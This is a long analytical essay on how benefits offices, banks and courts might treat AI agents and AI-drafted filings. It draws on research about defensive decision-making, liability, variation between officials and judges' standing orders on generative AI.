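Suppose a benefits office has accepted applications filed by residents' AI agents for two years. No rule mentions agents, and the clerks know which forms come from them. If the office then starts returning these forms, the likely legal result depends on how the office makes the change and on what the law already required.

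| What happens | Germany | England | US federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office returns one resident's form but still accepts similar ones | She can probably insist on equal treatment | A court may set the refusal aside as unfair or irrational | A court may set the refusal aside as arbitrary |
| It announces a date, gives reasons and stops for everyone | Probably lawful | Probably lawful if users could comment first | Probably lawful |
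| It stops for everyone without saying so | Lawful only if it had an objective reason | Probably unfair, unless something urgent justified it | Unlawful if the old practice counts as a policy |
| It discovers that a statute always required a human signature | No right to continued acceptance | Probably no right to continued acceptance | No right to continued acceptance |

The American column assumes a federal office, because the duty to explain comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies. A county office that handles food assistance answers largely to state administrative law, which varies by state. Two years is also short compared with the decades of reliance that the Supreme Court has distinguished from weaker claims. A resident who wins may gain little, since the court would normally send the matter back to the agency, which could adopt the same ban with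 a better explanation.

A signature requirement would not necessarily prevent an American resident from receiving food assistance. If she meets every condition for it, Congress has authorised the payment, unlike the one the pensioner sought in *Richmond*, and her dispute is over whether she applied properly. She might therefore be able to correct the form or file it again, though a clerk's earlier assurance would not excuse the defect.

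The timing of the change matters most to people who have already acted under the old practice. If a resident's agent filed her renewal on the Friday before the change and the office returned it after the deadline, she could lose a month's benefits through no fault of her own. The German police case supports accepting such applications, as the ministry did for officers already preparing to leave. A resident who only planned to use an agent next year has a much weaker claim, because she can still fill in the form by hand.

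This assumes that she can prove the practice. If the clerks didn't know which forms came from agents, the office could say that it never decided to accept them, and two years of processed applications might establish nothing. Even if the clerks knew, the evidence may be weak if nobody marked the files or if the office recorded the returned forms only as "incomplete".

A manager may also be reluctant to accept agents at all, for fear that the first acceptance will legally bind the office. The manager can reduce that risk by announcing the practice as a trial with an end date. A resident who has read the announcement could hardly claim to expect acceptance after that date, and the office would have an objective reason to treat later applicants differently.

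## Surveys and natural experiments on self-protective decisions

A manager who turns AI agents away because accepting the first one might bind the office may be giving sensible legal advice or making a defensive decision. The blame calculation showed why officials might make defensive decisions, but not how often they do. Researchers have studied this by surveying people and by comparing similar decisions made under different threats of liability. None of the studies below concerns AI agents.

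### A survey of 950 German managers

In *C. Y. A* (2018), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They explained that decision-makers frequently choose the option that protects them from possible bad consequences over the one that is best for the organisation, then asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past 12 months "had a defensive component".

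On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten decisions were defensive. Four in five reported at least one, and 17 per cent reported at least five.

The wording may have affected these answers. Telling people that defensive decisions are frequent makes it easier to admit to one, but it may also encourage them to look for one. On the other hand, people tend to under-report behavior that makes them look selfish, even in an anonymous survey. The figure is also not a count of bad decisions, because a partly defensive decision may still have been right.

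It is also unclear whom the 950 respondents represent. Each manager was supposed to forward the emailed invitation to the managers below, and Artinger and colleagues estimate that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 of the administration's roughly 20,000 managers. They suspect that managers who expected embarrassing answers did not pass it on, which would make the results too low. But people who felt that their office blamed them unfairly had more reason to complete the 15-minute questionnaire, which would make the results too high.

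Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team treated failure as something to learn from. The researchers measured this with eight statements, including that the team first responds to an error by looking for the person responsible, and that someone who makes a mistake would be well advised to hide it. Managers who spoke up to their own superiors also reported fewer defensive decisions. These two factors, together with job satisfaction, age, experience and several others, accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation between managers.

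The link with failure may not be causal either. Each manager described both the team and their own decisions in one sitting, and a manager who has just admitted to several defensive decisions may call the team harsh to justify them.

The managers' own examples are more informative about motives. Of the 298 relevant examples, 35 per cent involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19 per cent involved giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague on the team to avoid a confrontation, despite expecting serious harm to its work. Parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Few managers considered legal consequences an important reason.

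Some of the examples fit the definition only loosely. One manager stayed with a poor IT contractor because finding another would have taken effort, which sounds more like inertia than self-protection.

All 950 respondents supervised other people, so the survey did not cover counter staff. A manager can pick out ten important decisions from a year, but a benefits clerk may decide thousands of cases, none important enough to list. Defensive decisions were about as common at the lowest of the six management levels as at the top, which is some reason to expect them below management too. But a clerk who wants to avoid conflict could either accept a form that an AI agent filled in or send it back. Accepting it may be easiest if the resident is standing at the counter, while sending it back may be easiest if the resident is far away and the supervisor dislikes surprises.

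### Motivation, job security and the boss

Among 144 finance managers in German municipalities and federal agencies, public service motivation had no significant direct link to defensive decisions. Any connection ran through the managers' willingness to take risks. If that result holds more widely, an agency cannot rely on recruiting public-spirited clerks to prevent defensive decisions.

Working conditions seem to matter more. For *Defensive decision making*, Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021) surveyed 153 people twice. People were less defensive where they had more psychological safety, a shared belief that team members can safely take personal risks, such as admitting a mistake. Fear of losing their job made defensive decisions more likely. Staff who expect redundancies while their office brings in AI systems may therefore make especially cautious decisions about those systems, although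 the study did not examine this.

In an experiment on the team's role, reported in *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organisation scenarios that varied the team's psychological safety and whether its leader was authentic, roughly meaning open and true to their stated values. Managers made more defensive choices when psychological safety was low and the leader was not authentic. An authentic leader could make up for low psychological safety, but made no further difference when it was high.

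This is better evidence of cause and effect than the 2018 survey because the researchers controlled the scenarios, but it still shows what managers say they would do in an imagined case. In the same study, the researchers estimated that the opportunities lost to defensive decisions were worth 10.8 per cent of the organisation's annual revenue. They call this a first estimate, and it should not be applied to a benefits office, which has no comparable revenue to lose.

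### Military patients who cannot sue

Researchers can test the effect of fear of lawsuits directly in medicine, because some patients can sue and others with similar illnesses cannot. Surveys suggest that this fear is nearly universal among doctors. In one cited by Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 93 per cent of 824 US physicians said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. Estimates of its cost range from 2 or 3 per cent of US health spending to about 30 per cent.

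Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a peculiarity of the US Military Health System to measure part of the effect. Active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their relatives can. Both groups can sue over negligent treatment at a civilian hospital.

Military hospitals may be cheaper for reasons other than immunity from lawsuits, so comparing only service members in the two kinds of hospital would be misleading. Comparing the costs for relatives, who can sue, helps correct for this. In an invented example, an average stay for service members costs $9,000 in military hospitals and $10,000 in civilian ones, while one for relatives costs $9,500 and $10,000. Military hospitals are then $500 cheaper even for patients who can sue, so only the other $500 of the service members' $1,000 gap can be attributed to immunity.

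The researchers also looked at closures of military hospitals, which moved many service members into civilian care and so gave them the right to sue. Both methods gave similar results. Patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less inpatient care, measured by spending. Most of the difference was in diagnosis, where they had 22 per cent less testing. The records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

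Patients who could not sue received less care but did no worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions, which suggests that the additional tests given to other patients achieved little. The researchers did not regard this as conclusive. It is also impossible to tell from spending records what a doctor believed, so doctors may have ordered some of the extra tests out of honest caution.

The effect is real but much smaller than one might guess from the 93 per cent figure. Even if nearly every doctor occasionally orders an unnecessary test, total spending need not rise much. In *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, the researchers call the effect on US health spending limited.

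The result is hard to generalise beyond the military system because service members are healthier than most patients. Military doctors are also more often salaried, so they may gain less from extra tests than doctors who charge for each one. But the military setting makes the result more relevant to public employees, because a relative who sues over care at a military hospital sues the US government, not the doctor. Doctors there seem to respond to the prospect of a lawsuit even though they would not have to pay the damages.

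A doctor who fears a lawsuit usually orders more tests and procedures. The closest equivalent for a clerk is to ask for more paperwork, such as a second proof of identity or a signed statement that the resident has read what the agent wrote. This takes the clerk a few minutes but may delay the resident by days.

### Fear of the auditors in Italian public works

Prosecutors at Italy's Court of Auditors (*Corte dei conti*) can sue officials personally for losses to public funds. They act independently of the office that lost the money, whereas in other European countries that office decides whether to seek compensation, according to *Defensive Bureaucracy and Responsibility in the Italian Administrative System*, a research plan involving Italy's national school of administration (SNA). In one case, the prosecutors demanded €3.9 billion from former ministers and senior treasury officials over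 derivatives contracts.

This fear stopped a flood-protection project in Genoa for about three years. A losing bidder challenged the award of the works on the Bisagno, a torrent that floods the city. The administrative court declined to suspend the contract and said expressly that the public interest in the works came first, so the commissioner in charge could have gone ahead. But he might have been held personally liable if the bidder eventually won compensation, so he waited for the final judgment. Battini and Decarolis describe the case in *L'amministrazione si difende* and then look for the same behavior in data.

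Their first evidence comes from insurance. Since 2008 public bodies have not been allowed to buy their staff cover against the Court of Auditors, so officials who want it buy their own. In April 2018 the researchers collected 39,568 offers from a price-comparison website, covering every combination of job and policy. The median premium was about €300 a year. Raising the maximum payout twentyfold, from €250,000 to €5 million, only about doubled the median premium, from just under €200 to almost €400.

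These prices suggest that insurers expect few large claims. Officials seem to worry anyway, since the market exists, but the data cover only what insurers offered, not how many policies they sold.

The second test concerns the time between finishing a public project's design and opening its tender. The design is complete and no contractor is involved yet, so much of any delay comes from the office itself, which may be waiting or collecting opinions it does not strictly need. Among the 16,537 projects with usable dates, this stage took on average three times as long as planned.

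Battini and Decarolis compared these delays with the number of judgments issued by the Court's regional sections. A year with many tenders would produce both more court cases and more delays, so a simple correlation could mislead. They therefore used changes in administrative staffing at each regional court between 2012 and 2017. More staff let a court decide more cases, but should not otherwise affect how quickly a town opens a tender.

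One extra judgment increased the overrun by 1 per cent, which adds at most two days to a stage planned for 100 days that would typically take 300. This effect is modest, though it might add up because regions can differ by dozens of judgments a year. The estimate also uses only about a fifth of the projects in the database, since most records lacked a date or contained impossible dates. In a sample of about 70 judgments, the first ruling came on average 13 years after the tender, so officials who slow down are probably reacting to news of someone else's old case.

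### When officials can ask for an opinion

Battini and Decarolis later presented scenarios to 538 Italian procurement officers (*Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva*, 2020). The questions about defensive behavior came after the scenarios, so the term could not influence the officers' earlier answers. In three of the four scenarios, between 75 and 87 per cent of officers chose the non-defensive option, and typically 10 to 20 per cent chose the defensive one. When then asked directly how common defensive decisions were, the officers estimated 30 to 50 per cent.

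This gap is a reason for caution about the German survey, which relied on a direct question. People may overestimate how defensive their office is, or they may choose more bravely on paper than at work, and the Italian data cannot show which.

The fourth scenario let officers request an opinion from the national anti-corruption authority, though no law required one, and about 80 per cent did. Asking is not always defensive, since the authority may know the answer. But it was by far the most popular way to reduce personal risk, probably because it looks responsible and someone else bears the delay. A clerk who sets aside an AI agent's form until head office replies to her email is doing much the same. If head office has no deadline for replying, the delay can become a refusal that nobody decided on.

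Litigation can change what an office does afterwards. Maltese and Rovigatti (2026), in *Administrative litigation and public procurement outcomes*, linked all Italian procurement procedures from 2023 to 2025 to court records. Only 0.4 per cent of procedures attracted an appeal, but authorities that faced one went on to publish 30 per cent fewer public-works tenders, which were 55 per cent smaller on average. They also shifted from open competitions towards direct awards. The changes were larger in municipalities with less administrative capacity, where officials may have been frightened or may have had too few staff to fight a court case and run a tender at once.

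Other pressures push officials towards formal procedures. Cavalieri, in *Political competition and the use of discretionary procedures in public procurement*, studied Italian municipalities where the Five Star Movement, then a new party campaigning on honesty in government, entered local politics. Opposition from the party made officials 4 to 7 per cent less likely to use negotiated procedures instead of formal auctions. Officials may have been protecting themselves, or they may have been doing fewer favours for firms they knew, and the two can look the same in the data.

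### Italy's liability shield and the law that replaced it

In July 2020 the Italian government tried to make officials less afraid of signing things. It issued a decree that made them liable before the Court of Auditors only for harm they had caused intentionally. Until then they had also been liable for gross negligence. Lorenzoni (2023), in *Defensive Bureaucracy in Italy*, explains that prosecutors now had to prove that the official wanted to cause the damage. The decree did not cover omissions, so officials who failed to act were still liable for gross negligence.

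The decree reduced officials' risk of being blamed for acting, but not for failing to act. If officials delay because they fear liability, this was a sensible design and should have led to faster decisions.

The reform's effects are unknown. Lorenzoni wrote in 2023 that it was too soon to assess them, and there appears to be no published estimate since. They would be difficult to measure because the shield applied across the whole country at once, so there is no unshielded region to compare. It also took effect during the pandemic, shortly before large amounts of EU recovery money arrived with strict deadlines, and the same decree narrowed the crime of abuse of office.

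The litigation study indirectly suggests that protection from the Court of Auditors did not remove every reason for caution. The shield was in force throughout 2023 to 2025, yet authorities that faced an appeal still cut back their tenders sharply. An appeal brings delay, extra work and embarrassment whether or not an official has to pay anything.

The January 2026 reform restored liability for gross negligence after five years in which officials were liable only for intent, as Vigili del Fuoco (2026), a publication of the Italian fire service, explains. Commentators sometimes wrongly describe the reform as making the shield permanent. The restored liability is narrower than the old version and costs officials less. The law's official text, *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026), defines gross negligence as a manifest breach of the law or a plain misreading of the facts in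 the file. An official who follows prevailing case law or the opinion of a competent authority is not grossly negligent. Officials are still liable only for intent in certain settlements, including tax settlements.

The law also caps what an official pays, except for intentional harm or unlawful enrichment, at 30 per cent of the loss or twice the official's annual gross pay, whichever is lower. An official who earns €30,000 a year would pay at most €12,000 if her gross negligence cost the state €40,000, and at most €60,000 if it cost €1 million.

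Anyone taking up a post managing public money must now buy insurance against gross negligence before starting. For procedures under the recovery plan, officials responsible for a delay of more than 10 per cent face fines of between €150 and two years' pay. The fines give them a reason not to wait, but would not apply to a clerk handling ordinary benefit claims.

Rebecchi (2026), a regional prosecutor at the Court, says in *Relazione del Procuratore regionale Paolo Luigi Rebecchi* that the reform has already changed what prosecutors can claim, affecting both the grounds for damages actions and their size. This evidence does not show whether officials now decide faster.

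For an official dealing with an AI agent, the new definition may help more than the cap. Judges must consider how clear and precise the broken rule was, and an official can hardly commit a manifest breach of a rule that does not mention agents. That protection works only if officials know about and trust it. Di Donato (2023) reports wide agreement that unclear and overlapping rules encourage defensive administration, and the Italian research plan stresses that officials respond more to perceived risk than to actual risk. A clerk with no rule to follow may therefore feel more exposed, even though the law would treat her most leniently in that situation.

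### Banks that report too much

The threat of heavy fines affects what bank compliance officers report as well as which payments they stop. In most countries banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and a needless report does a bank little harm. US law protects banks from lawsuits by customers they have reported and forbids them to tell those customers, so the people best placed to object to a mistaken report never learn of it.

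*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 International Monetary Fund working paper by the economist Előd Takáts, models how fines can lead banks to report too many payments. In the model, a bank knows more than the government about how suspicious a payment is, but cannot easily prove it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and can later fine the bank for laundering it did not report. Without the threat of a fine, the bank would not monitor payments. But as the fine grows, the bank reports payments that are less and less suspicious, until its reports no longer help investigators decide where to look.

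An example with invented figures illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a bank processes a million payments. One thousand look very suspicious, and 10 per cent of those are laundering. Another 99,000 look slightly odd, and 0.1 per cent of those are laundering. Only 18 of the remaining 900,000 are laundering. Filing a report costs $50, so the bank reports a payment whenever the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds $50. Investigators can examine only 1,000 reports and cannot tell which are the most promising.

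| Fine per missed case | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases investigators can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| $200,000 | 100,000 | 199 | 2 |
| $3 million | 1,000,000 | 217 | Fewer than 1 |

After the tenfold increase in the fine, the reports include almost twice as many laundering cases, but investigators find 98 fewer cases. At the highest fine, the bank reports everything and no longer has a reason to monitor its payments. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report, which would discourage banks from filing weak reports.

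The model exaggerates the damage in one respect. In real reports, banks explain why they were suspicious, and investigators can search the reports by name, so a weak report may become useful years later when the same person turns up in another case. Better software for sorting reports would also reduce the harm. The model is most convincing about the direction of the incentive.

US banks filed about 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000. In the 2024 fiscal year, US financial institutions of all kinds filed about 4.7 million, according to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that receives them. This comparison overstates the support for the theory of defensive filing, because more types of business now have to report, and online payments and fraud have both increased. The totals alone cannot show how many reports were defensive.

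Payments by AI agents could easily add to the reports that officers file to protect themselves. An agent that compares prices overnight and then pays eleven unfamiliar merchants in four minutes may look like a thief with a stolen card. An officer who understands what happened could clear the alert, but would have to defend that judgement if the payments proved fraudulent. Filing a report is safer for the officer, and if most officers do so, reports will accumulate about customers who use agents, without those customers knowing.

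### Closing accounts to avoid risk

A bank that reports a customer can still be fined over that customer's next payment, so it has to close the account to end its exposure. Dropping whole groups of customers instead of judging each one is called "de-risking". Often the customer was never very profitable, so a small increase in compliance costs or regulatory attention is enough to make the account not worth keeping.

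GAO surveyed US banks along the border with Mexico for a 2018 report. It estimated that 80 per cent of them, plus or minus 11 percentage points, limited or did not offer accounts to customers regarded as high-risk because such customers drew closer oversight from regulators. GAO said this could indicate de-risking, but some of these customers presumably did launder money, in which case refusing them is what the law intends.

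Closing an account does more harm than filing an unnecessary report. The customer may lose the means to receive wages or pay rent, and the bank may be unable to explain the closure without revealing that it filed a report. Closure also stops the bank from gathering evidence, as refusing agents does for a clerk. A bank that drops every customer who uses a certain kind of agent will never find out how many of those customers were honest.

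An account holder who hears that using AI agents leads to account closures will probably stop using them or hide their use. The bank's officers would then have a de facto policy against agents, even if each officer had decided only that one customer was too much trouble.

### Why managers seldom name the law

German managers rarely blamed the law for their defensive decisions, yet doctors treat patients differently when those patients can sue. The simplest explanation is that the two groups face different risks. Lawsuits are a familiar danger for American doctors, but a German manager who hires the weaker candidate is far more likely to face anger from a colleague than a lawsuit.

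The findings also differ in what they measure, since the managers described the main reason for a decision, while the medical study measured how much treatment changed when one threat disappeared. A 5 per cent difference in spending could mean that law is a minor motive in most decisions and a decisive one in a few. The Italian tender delays are consistent with this, since even officials who face personal lawsuits reacted only slightly to each additional judgment.

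Fear of legal trouble may also reach people through their superiors. If a supervisor who worries about an audit tells a clerk to be careful, the clerk would mention pressure from above to a researcher, and the German survey would have counted her decision under that heading. The survey therefore probably understates the role of law, but not by enough to make law the main motive, because the largest group of examples concerned conflict with colleagues and subordinates.

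These differences suggest that officials will be defensive about AI agents for different reasons in different jobs. A compliance officer has good reason to worry about fines, and a manager's reassurance will not change what a regulator can do to the bank. A benefits clerk in most countries is unlikely to end up in court over an agent's form. She is more likely to remember what happened to the last colleague who tried something new, and her supervisor's reaction to the first mistake with an agent may influence her more than any change in liability law.

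## Measured differences between officials who handle the same kind of case

Two benefits clerks with different supervisors may treat the same agent-filed form differently. Comparing their refusal rates for such forms does not prove that they do, because one clerk may get harder cases. Researchers avoid this problem by studying offices that assign cases at random or by sending officials requests that are identical except for one detail.

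### How to separate the official from the case

If an office assigns cases by lottery or strict rotation, each official receives roughly the same mix over time. A large gap between two officials' decisions must then come from the officials.

Suppose two clerks each receive 100 randomly assigned cases, and one admits 80 while the other admits 40. If both had decided the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed on at least 40. They would disagree on exactly 40 only if the lenient clerk would admit everyone the strict clerk admits. If the strict clerk's 40 included all 20 people the lenient clerk refuses, they would disagree on 80.

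The gap between two officials' rates is the minimum amount by which they disagree. Two clerks who each admit half their cases have no gap, yet they could disagree about every applicant. Measuring disagreement directly requires giving the same case to two officials, as one trial did with food inspectors.

Small caseloads can also produce misleading gaps. Two equally strict clerks with ten cases each could easily end up 20 percentage points apart by luck, but luck would almost never produce a 40-point gap over 100 cases each. Even a reliable gap doesn't show which clerk is right or why they differ. In the urn model, for example, chance in the first few rulings was enough to make two offices differ permanently.

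Random assignment of cases lets researchers compare officials with one another. In an audit study, researchers test whether officials treat groups of people differently by sending the officials matched requests that vary only in a detail such as the sender's name. Each official usually gets one request, so the results apply to officials on average and cannot show that a particular official is unfair.

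Matching cases matters because a raw gap between groups can have causes other than bias. Herndon (2026) found that racial gaps in signature checks on US postal ballots were largely driven by age, since non-White voters tend to be younger. But in Herndon's survey experiments, ordinary people were still more likely to accept White voters' signatures when everything else was equal.

### Asylum: the luck of the draw

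People who ask for asylum in the United States usually see an asylum officer first. If the officer does not approve the claim, it normally goes to an immigration judge, who hears it afresh. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 133,000 decisions by 884 officers and 140,000 by 225 judges. Asylum offices assign cases to officers randomly, and immigration courts distribute cases among judges without regard to the merits of each case.

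The researchers looked at countries whose nationals often win asylum and compared judges in the same courthouse who had each decided at least 50 cases from the same country. The last column below shows the result of the clerks' calculation for the two most extreme judges in each court.

| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate | Least possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
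| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 83% of cases |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 91% of cases |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 81% of cases |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 72% of cases |

Comparing the most extreme judges exaggerates the differences most applicants face. Of about 74 judges in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, most had overall grant rates within 50 per cent of their court's average, while 32 per cent were further above or below it.

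The asylum officers resemble benefits clerks more than the judges do, because they get weekly training and a supervisor reviews every decision. In one regional office, only one officer in 11 was far from the office average across all the countries studied. But for Indian applicants, 15 of the same office's 39 officers were far from the average, and their grant rates ran from 3 to 88 per cent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers may have disagreed about how much persecution or fraud there was in Indian cases.

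Staff who agree about most of their work can still disagree widely about one kind of case, even when a supervisor checks each file. A benefits office that handles ordinary applications consistently could be just as divided over AI agents.

The study's test for outliers cannot identify unusually generous officers when the average grant rate is high. In another office, where the average grant rate for Ethiopians was 72 per cent, an officer would have had to grant more than 108 per cent of claims to count as unusually generous. No officer there counted as an outlier, but the test could only have identified unusually strict officers.

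People with a good claim and a strict judge lose the most, because they may be deported to the country they fled. Applicants without a lawyer won 16.3 per cent of their cases, compared with 45.6 per cent for those with one. Lawyers may choose stronger cases, which would explain part of this gap. Female judges granted 53.8 per cent of claims, and male judges granted 37.3 per cent.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues do not assume that an outlier is wrong. A judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding fairly among colleagues who are too harsh.

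Large gaps persisted long after the study. In the six years to September 2024, individual judges in San Francisco had asylum denial rates ranging from 1.3 to 91.6 per cent, according to TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024). TRAC is a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains court records through freedom of information requests. It also finds larger gaps in courts with more judges, partly because the highest and lowest rates in a larger group tend to be further apart.

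The courts have changed since then. TRAC (2026) reports that judges denied 94 per cent of the asylum claims they decided in June 2026. It counted 279 judges who had been dismissed or had resigned, and found that about three-quarters of 130 who stayed had raised their denial rates. EOIR (2026), the agency that runs the courts, announced that it had hired more than 300 permanent judges in a year and described its judges as committed to deciding cases "uniformly".

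Two judges who each deny 94 per cent of the same cases can disagree on at most 12 per cent of them. If most judges are now near that average, the choice of judge matters less than it did, mainly because nearly everyone loses. The mix of claims may also have changed, and we can't tell from denial rates how many refusals were correct. An agency could make its decisions consistent by refusing everybody, and an office where every clerk turns AI agents away is consistent in the same way.

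An office can be unpredictable even when its individual officials are predictable. According to TRAC's records, one Houston judge denied 150 of the 152 asylum claims she decided between October 2020 and June 2026, when the national denial rate was 62.9 per cent. Her next decision would be easy to predict, but applicants cannot rely on a judge's habits when they decide whether to apply, because they do not yet know who will hear the case.

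### Disability benefits: who depends on the examiner

Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, called the asylum findings "deja vu" because decision-makers at other agencies had long shown similar disparities. The US disability insurance programme is one of the best-measured examples. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, studied 2.2 million applications that about 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. In most offices, a computer program assigned each new file to the next available examiner. The researchers adjusted for the exceptions, which covered terminal illness and some trainees.

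On average, examiners approved 36 per cent of applicants at the first decision. Approval rates ranged from 17 to 64 per cent after excluding the strictest and the most lenient 1 per cent of examiners. Some of this variation arose because examiners handled different cases, and adjusting for the mix of cases reduced the typical spread by about two-fifths.

Maestas and colleagues then estimated how often the choice of examiner determined whether an applicant eventually got benefits, after any appeal. Applicants whose examiner had an approval rate 10 percentage points higher were 2.3 percentage points more likely to end up with benefits. Extending this from an examiner who approves nobody to one who approves everybody implies that 23 per cent of applicants would have had a different final result with at least one other examiner in the same office. At the first decision, before appeals corrected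 some of the differences, the share was 60 per cent.

Both figures depend on very unusual examiners. Without the top and bottom 1 per cent of examiners, the 23 per cent falls to just under 11. If the office gave every case to an examiner with an average approval rate, only about 2 per cent of final outcomes would change. The 23 per cent measures how many people an extreme examiner could affect, so the 2 per cent is closer to how many are ordinarily affected.

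The calculation, like the 40-case minimum for the two clerks, also assumes that lenient examiners would approve everyone strict ones approve. If examiners are strict about different things, more people's outcomes depend on which examiner they are assigned.

The examiner decided the eventual outcome for 32 per cent of applicants with mental disorders, but for only 16 per cent of those with conditions such as back pain. The examiner also decided it more often for applicants who were under 30 or over 60 and for those with low past earnings. Perhaps examiners have less to go on in the file when the illness is mental or the work history is short, and so rely more on their own judgement.

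Appeals helped many applicants who were assigned a strict examiner. About three-quarters of those who appealed a refusal eventually won, though 35 per cent of refused applicants never appealed. Cases that reached a judge took 811 days on average, and applicants who earned more than a modest amount while they waited put their claims at risk.

When an AI agent files a resident's form and a clerk returns it marked "incomplete", the resident may have no formal refusal to appeal against. Differences between clerks would then affect the final result with less correction than in the disability programme.

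### Election offices: the same question from different names

On 4 September 2012, two months before a presidential election, local election officials across the United States received short emails from fictitious senders named José Martinez, Luis Rodriguez, Greg Walsh or Jake Mueller. Some of the emails mentioned news about voter identification laws and asked what the sender needed to do to vote. Others asked whether people had to vote in a primary to vote in the general election.

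In *What Do I Need to Vote?*, White, Nathan and Faller (2014) paired similar counties or towns within each state and randomly chose which one in each pair would receive a message from a sender with a Latino name. Across 6,825 offices in 46 states, officials were about 5 percentage points less likely to answer the identification question when the sender had a Latino name. The gap was about 2 points for the simpler question about primaries, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

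Latino senders who did get a reply about identification were 4 percentage points less likely to get a fully accurate one. Officials more often sidestepped their question, for instance by asking them to phone the office. Such unequal treatment is hard to notice because each sender sees only one polite reply.

Besides the gap between groups, accuracy was low whatever the sender's name. Only 46 per cent of the emails about identification got an accurate answer of any kind.

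The researchers found no measurable gap in places subject to special federal monitoring under the Voting Rights Act, and a 5-point gap elsewhere. Monitoring may have made officials more careful, but the government did not choose those places at random, and they differ from others in many ways.

Hughes, Gell-Redman and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent Bias Among Local Election Officials*, repeated the exercise eight days before the 2016 election, with more names.

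| Sender's name suggested | Share who got a reply |
|---|---|
| White | 61.3% |
| Black | 61.4% |
| Latino | 58.4% |
| Arab or Muslim | 50.1% |

The Latino gap was smaller than in 2012 and could be due to chance on its own, but combining the two studies gives a clear gap of 4.4 points. The result for Black names is surprising, and the researchers warn that a name alone may not trigger a bias that a person's appearance would. During the study, a national association reportedly warned election officials about suspicious emails, but the pattern had already appeared by then, so the warning probably does not explain the results.

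This time the emails also contained an invisible image that recorded when someone opened them. Officials opened messages from Arab or Muslim names 6.8 percentage points less often than those from White names, which means that much of the unequal treatment happened before anyone read the question. Officials with crowded inboxes could also leave messages that look automated unopened.

This method would work well for studying how officials treat AI agents. A researcher could send offices matched enquiries, half of them stating that an AI agent wrote on a resident's behalf, and compare the replies. Each enquiry took officials only about three minutes in 2016. Full benefit applications from invented people would take far longer and might break the law, so an audit probably couldn't test the decision that matters most, whether to approve an application.

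### Judges' own orders on generative AI

The closest direct evidence on AI comes from American judges. In June 2023 a New York court penalised two lawyers for a filing that contained case citations invented by an AI tool. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* describes the case as prompting several judges to write their own orders on AI. These judges all faced the same new problem without instructions on how to solve it.

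The counts below come from *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a tracker the law firm Ropes & Gray has kept since January 2024. The firm added filters by type of order in May 2026.

| Position on AI | Entries in the tracker |
|---|---|
| Prohibits its use | 5 |
| Requires disclosure, verification or both | 145 |
| Suggests caution | 357 |

These figures count tracker entries, not judges, and one entry can fall into several categories. The tracker includes court-wide rules and rulings in individual cases as well as judges' orders, but it leaves out judges and courts that have said nothing. In February 2024, about 2 per cent of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges had an order on AI, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (Martinson, 2025)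 reports that only a handful more issued orders or guidelines in the first half of 2025. Saying nothing is probably still the most common position, and it leaves filers with the ordinary duty to check what they submit.

Judges can require disclosure that AI was involved, certification by a person who vouches for the result, or both, as many orders do. Judge Peter Weinmann of Erie County, New York, for example, requires certification that a human being has reviewed and verified the filing. Yeary (2026) lists his order among several of this kind.

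Suppose a woman representing herself drafts a motion with a chatbot. She looks up every case it cites, corrects the mistakes and files the motion without mentioning the chatbot.

| Courtroom | What happens to her motion |
|---|---|
| Federal court, Eastern District of Missouri | She has broken a ban on AI drafting that applies to people without a lawyer |
| Judge Michael Baylson, federal court in Philadelphia | She has to state that she used AI and certify that she verified every citation |
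| Judge Marty McGee, state court in Cabarrus County, North Carolina | The motion is acceptable as it is |

The motion is equally accurate in all three courtrooms. Brown, Walters and colleagues (2024) describe the Missouri rule, and *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* quotes Baylson's 2023 order. According to RAILS (2026), a network for responsible AI in legal services, McGee's order, which took effect in December 2025, requires disclosure when AI creates, alters or analyses evidence but not when it helps with drafting.

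Judges who require disclosure can differ on what must be disclosed. Baylson's order covers any artificial intelligence, while Judge Brantley Starr's order in Texas covered only generative AI. As Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023) points out, lawyers had used machine learning in research and document review for years, so Baylson's wording could cover tools that nobody had thought to disclose. National Law Review found no district-wide or statewide rule on disclosure in New York, so the duty there depends on the individual judge.

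People without lawyers bear much of the burden. The Missouri ban applies only to them. Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* describes a Texas court that requires every filer, including people representing themselves, to certify that a lawyer licensed in Texas has checked any AI-generated material. This is close to a ban for someone who used a chatbot because she could not afford a lawyer. Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker* notes that some rules treat Lexis and Westlaw, the main paid legal databases, differently from other AI tools, which may disadvantage people without access to them.

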